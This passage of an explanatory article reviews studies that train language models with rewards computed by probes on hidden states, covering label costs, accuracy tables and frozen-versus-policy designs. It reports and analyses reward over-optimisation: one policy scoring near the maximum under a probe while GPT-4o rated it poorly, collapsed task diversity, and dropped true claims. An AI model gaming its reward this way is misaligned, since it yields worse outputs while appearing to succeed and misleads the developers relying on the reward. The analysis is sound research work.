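Prasad and colleagues also trained Gemma directly on the labelled corrections and retractions. This reduced false claims by 39% when the probes flagged claims and the corrections were placed in the text, but the model on its own did not improve. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's written ratings as the reward, and the policy made more false claims. The hidden states therefore contained information about errors that was missing from the written ratings. Computing rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800 with the probes, excluding the cost of labelling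 their training data, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

The study did not plot the proxy reward against a gold reward during training, which is the usual way to measure exploitation. Gemini graded the policy at several points, and the number of false claims levelled off after about 300 updates, while the share of flagged errors that the policy corrected was still rising. Without the probes' scores at the same points, we can't tell whether the proxy reward had begun to rise without real improvement. Gemini supplied both the labels and the grades, so any mistakes it made consistently would not show up.

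The trained model does not seem to have exploited the reward in crude ways. It made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it had not just become vaguer. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of blind comparisons. But the trained model kept almost none of the true claims that the probes flagged by mistake, whereas the original model had kept 37%. This would be expected from a reward that gives no credit for keeping a claim, even if the probes that score corrections and retractions were perfect.

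### Scoring rubrics with 450 labelled responses

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer labels in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular question, each with a weight. The probe estimates the probability that an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. If a criterion with weight 3 has a probability of 0.9 and one with weight 1 has a probability of 0.4, the reward is (3 × 0.9 + 0.4) / 4, or 0.775.

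The probe is linear and takes as input the hidden states of a frozen Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model's prompt contains the question, the answer and one criterion, and the labels are GPT-4o's verdicts on whether the answer meets the criterion. Xie and colleagues fitted the reward probe on 450 responses and used another 50 to choose its settings. The 500 responses needed 3,766 verdicts, which cost about $2.43.

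A separate test varied the number of training questions. The measure is the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria the answer met and one for criteria it did not meet.

| Training questions | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.767 |
| 100 | 0.805 |
| 250 | 0.818 |
| 500 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 0.834 |

Asking the same small model for a verdict gave only 0.443. Fifty questions provide about 750 verdicts, since each has two answers and around 7.5 criteria. But the researchers also used about 3,000 verdicts from 200 other questions to choose the layer and the threshold, so the smallest total was about 3,750 verdicts.

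The curve may be flat because the probe only has to learn to tell whether an answer meets a requirement stated in the prompt. Someone still has to write down what people want for each question. The probe partly generalized to new cases. It scored 0.741 when the test included answers from two other model families, and 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for a probe fitted on medicine.

Xie and colleagues used the probe to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on 1,600 science questions. On 100 held-out questions, GPT-4o's rubric score for the policy rose from 0.232 to 0.643. The next table compares the probe with larger judges. The accuracy column comes from the separate test on fixed answers, and the mean reward comes from a small sample of the policy's answers late in training.

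| Source of the reward | Accuracy on fixed answers (average F1) | Mean reward late in training | Policy's score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.643 |
| Probe on the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.594 |

The probe that judged fixed answers most accurately produced the worst policy when used as the reward. It scored every sampled answer close to the maximum, but GPT-4o gave the policy only about half marks on the held-out questions. This gap suggests over-optimisation, as does the gap for the smaller probe (0.911 against 0.643).

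Xie and colleagues offer a different explanation: when rewards are all close to 1, the policy has little to learn from. Their training method, GRPO, compares four answers to the same question, and with the larger probe the rewards in each group differed by only about 0.0005. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which would magnify even meaningless differences of that size. Both explanations may be right, since the policy could have learned to write answers that the probe overrates and then had nothing useful left to learn. GPT-4o's scores at earlier points in training would show whether quality had peaked and then fallen.

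Members of the research team compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy in 72 of 100 cases and the original in 6. The trained policy therefore improved on these questions, but the comparison doesn't measure how much it lost to over-optimisation, because an over-optimised policy can still be better than the original model. The small probe's advantage over the larger model's written verdicts is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the scores of the policies trained on them overlap. The probe did use much less computing time for judging, 2.3 hours compared with 25.

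### Rewarding a model for writing useful tasks

Some labels take a lot of computing to produce. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write practice tasks for a second model, the solver. A task counts as useful if the solver succeeds on one, two or three of eight attempts, since the solver learns little from tasks it always or never solves. Checking this during training would take eight attempts for every new task. They instead labelled a set of tasks once, fitted a probe to a frozen copy of the task writer, and used the probe's score as the reward. A program separately checked each task and penalised invalid ones.

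The probes used between 1,757 and 4,680 labelled tasks and were not very accurate. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on useful tasks and on the rest, ranged from 59% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the preference probes described above had similar accuracy. Even so, the share of useful tasks roughly doubled on coding puzzles, as the next table shows for solvers of two sizes.

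| Solver | Reward | Useful tasks | Valid tasks | Tasks on the most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | No training | 10.1% | 66.5% | 32% |
| 3 billion parameters | One probe | 20.0% | 90.9% | 74% |
| 3 billion parameters | Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 83.5% | 69% |
| 7 billion parameters | No training | 5.3% | 67.5% | 29% |
| 7 billion parameters | One probe | 12.6% | 88.3% | 67% |
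| 7 billion parameters | Lower score of two probes | 9.8% | 84.6% | 54% |

Part of the improvement comes from the validity check. For the smaller solver, the share of valid tasks that were useful rose from about 15% to 22%, so the probe accounts for only about half of the doubling. In a harder test, a model with 27 billion parameters inserted bugs into real software for a solver to repair. In a single run, on software that neither the probe nor the task writer had been trained on, useful tasks rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, though fewer of the bugs were valid.

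Wolf and colleagues also trained a task writer by running the solver during training. This took 53,664 solver attempts, compared with 22,592 to label the probe's tasks, and only 14.0% of the resulting tasks were useful. Almost all of the gain came from writing more valid tasks. A likely reason is that only about one task in ten earned a reward for usefulness, while the probe gave every valid task a graded score.

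The probe's reward also made the tasks much less varied. For the smaller solver, 74% were about sorting. On maths problems, the output collapsed completely when the penalty on divergence was weak. A set of practice tasks that are mostly about sorting is less valuable than the usefulness figure suggests, though some narrowing is reasonable if useful tasks are concentrated in a few topics. Taking the lower score of two probes, as in the ensembles described above, reduced the concentration but also produced fewer useful tasks. In a small test, Wolf and colleagues also trained an additional probe on tasks that the first had overrated, which kept most of the improvement and avoided the collapse.

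Accuracy was a poor guide to which probe would work best as a reward. Improvement was more closely related to the spread of the probe's scores on the original model's tasks. This is consistent with the problem Xie and colleagues had with their larger probe, whose scores hardly differed. Developers can measure the spread before training without extra labels, but a wide spread doesn't help if the scores are wrong.

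### Reading a frozen copy or the policy itself

The main design choice is whether the probe f reads the hidden states h₀ of a frozen model or the hidden states h_θ of the policy, whose weights θ change during training. The reward for answer y to prompt x is f(h₀(x, y)) in the first case and f(h_θ(x, y)) in the second.

All three training experiments computed the reward from a frozen model's hidden states. Because that model doesn't change, the same text always gets the same score, and the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. If the probe instead used the hidden states of the policy being trained, training could change those states so that the score no longer reflected human preferences.

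Using a frozen copy reduces some of the efficiency advantage of probes, because a second model has to read every answer. The copy can need little extra memory when the policy is trained with LoRA, since leaving out the added matrices recovers the original model. The frozen model can also be a different model from the policy. Xie and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to score a larger policy. Wolf and colleagues used a probe on a Qwen model to train Mistral 7B, and its share of useful coding tasks rose from 5.2% to 9.6%.

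After training, Prasad and colleagues tested whether they still needed the frozen copy to choose among candidate corrections. The policy resolved about 55% of correctly flagged errors whether the probes read its own states or the frozen copy's. The probes therefore still worked on the trained policy. But the policy had been trained only against scores from the frozen copy, so the result doesn't show that using the policy's own states as the reward would be safe. Prasad and colleagues add that even the frozen copy might no longer be enough under stronger optimisation.

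Using a frozen copy does not prevent the policy from over-optimising the reward through the text it writes. Wolf and colleagues used one, and their tasks still narrowed. The limits set by the number of labels and the divergence budget also still apply. A divergence penalty may constrain the policy less than it appears to. Prasad and colleagues replaced their reference model with the current policy every 192 updates, so the penalty did not keep the policy near its starting point.

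### Whether a simple probe is harder to exploit

Prasad and colleagues argue that a simple probe reduces the risk of exploitation. A probe can express fewer functions than a large reward model, so fewer wrong functions fit a limited set of labels, and it starts from features the model learned in pretraining.

But a small output layer can still have many weights. Prasad and colleagues' correction probe uses attention to combine states from many tokens. For Gemma, whose states have 3,840 entries, the probe has about 7.9 million weights, more than the 4.2 million in the LoRA example near the start. It is still restricted, because it can't change the features it reads. An ordinary linear probe has only a few thousand weights, but 500 labels leave most of those undetermined too.

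Restricting the probe to linear functions can also exclude the function that people's preferences follow. Suppose people want long answers to legal questions and short answers to greetings, and the hidden state records only the length of the answer and the type of question. The type of question adds the same amount to a linear probe's score for every answer to a prompt, so it can't affect which answer scores higher. The probe must therefore favour longer answers to both kinds of prompt or shorter answers to both. If the two kinds are equally common, it is right half the time, however many labels it is trained on. Training a model against it would make answers to greetings too long or legal answers too short. A more flexible predictor could learn the rule, and so could a linear probe if the hidden state had an entry for whether the length suits the question.

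The experiments offer little evidence that simplicity alone protects against over-optimisation. Xie and colleagues used only linear probes as rewards, yet under the probe on the 8-billion-parameter model, a policy that GPT-4o rated poorly scored close to the maximum. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation than smaller ones, although all of those models were fine-tuned. None of the three training studies compares a simple probe with a more flexible reward model at the same number of labels and the same divergence. Such a comparison would also have to measure the final policy's quality, because a probe that cannot represent what people want might show little exploitation and still train a poor model.
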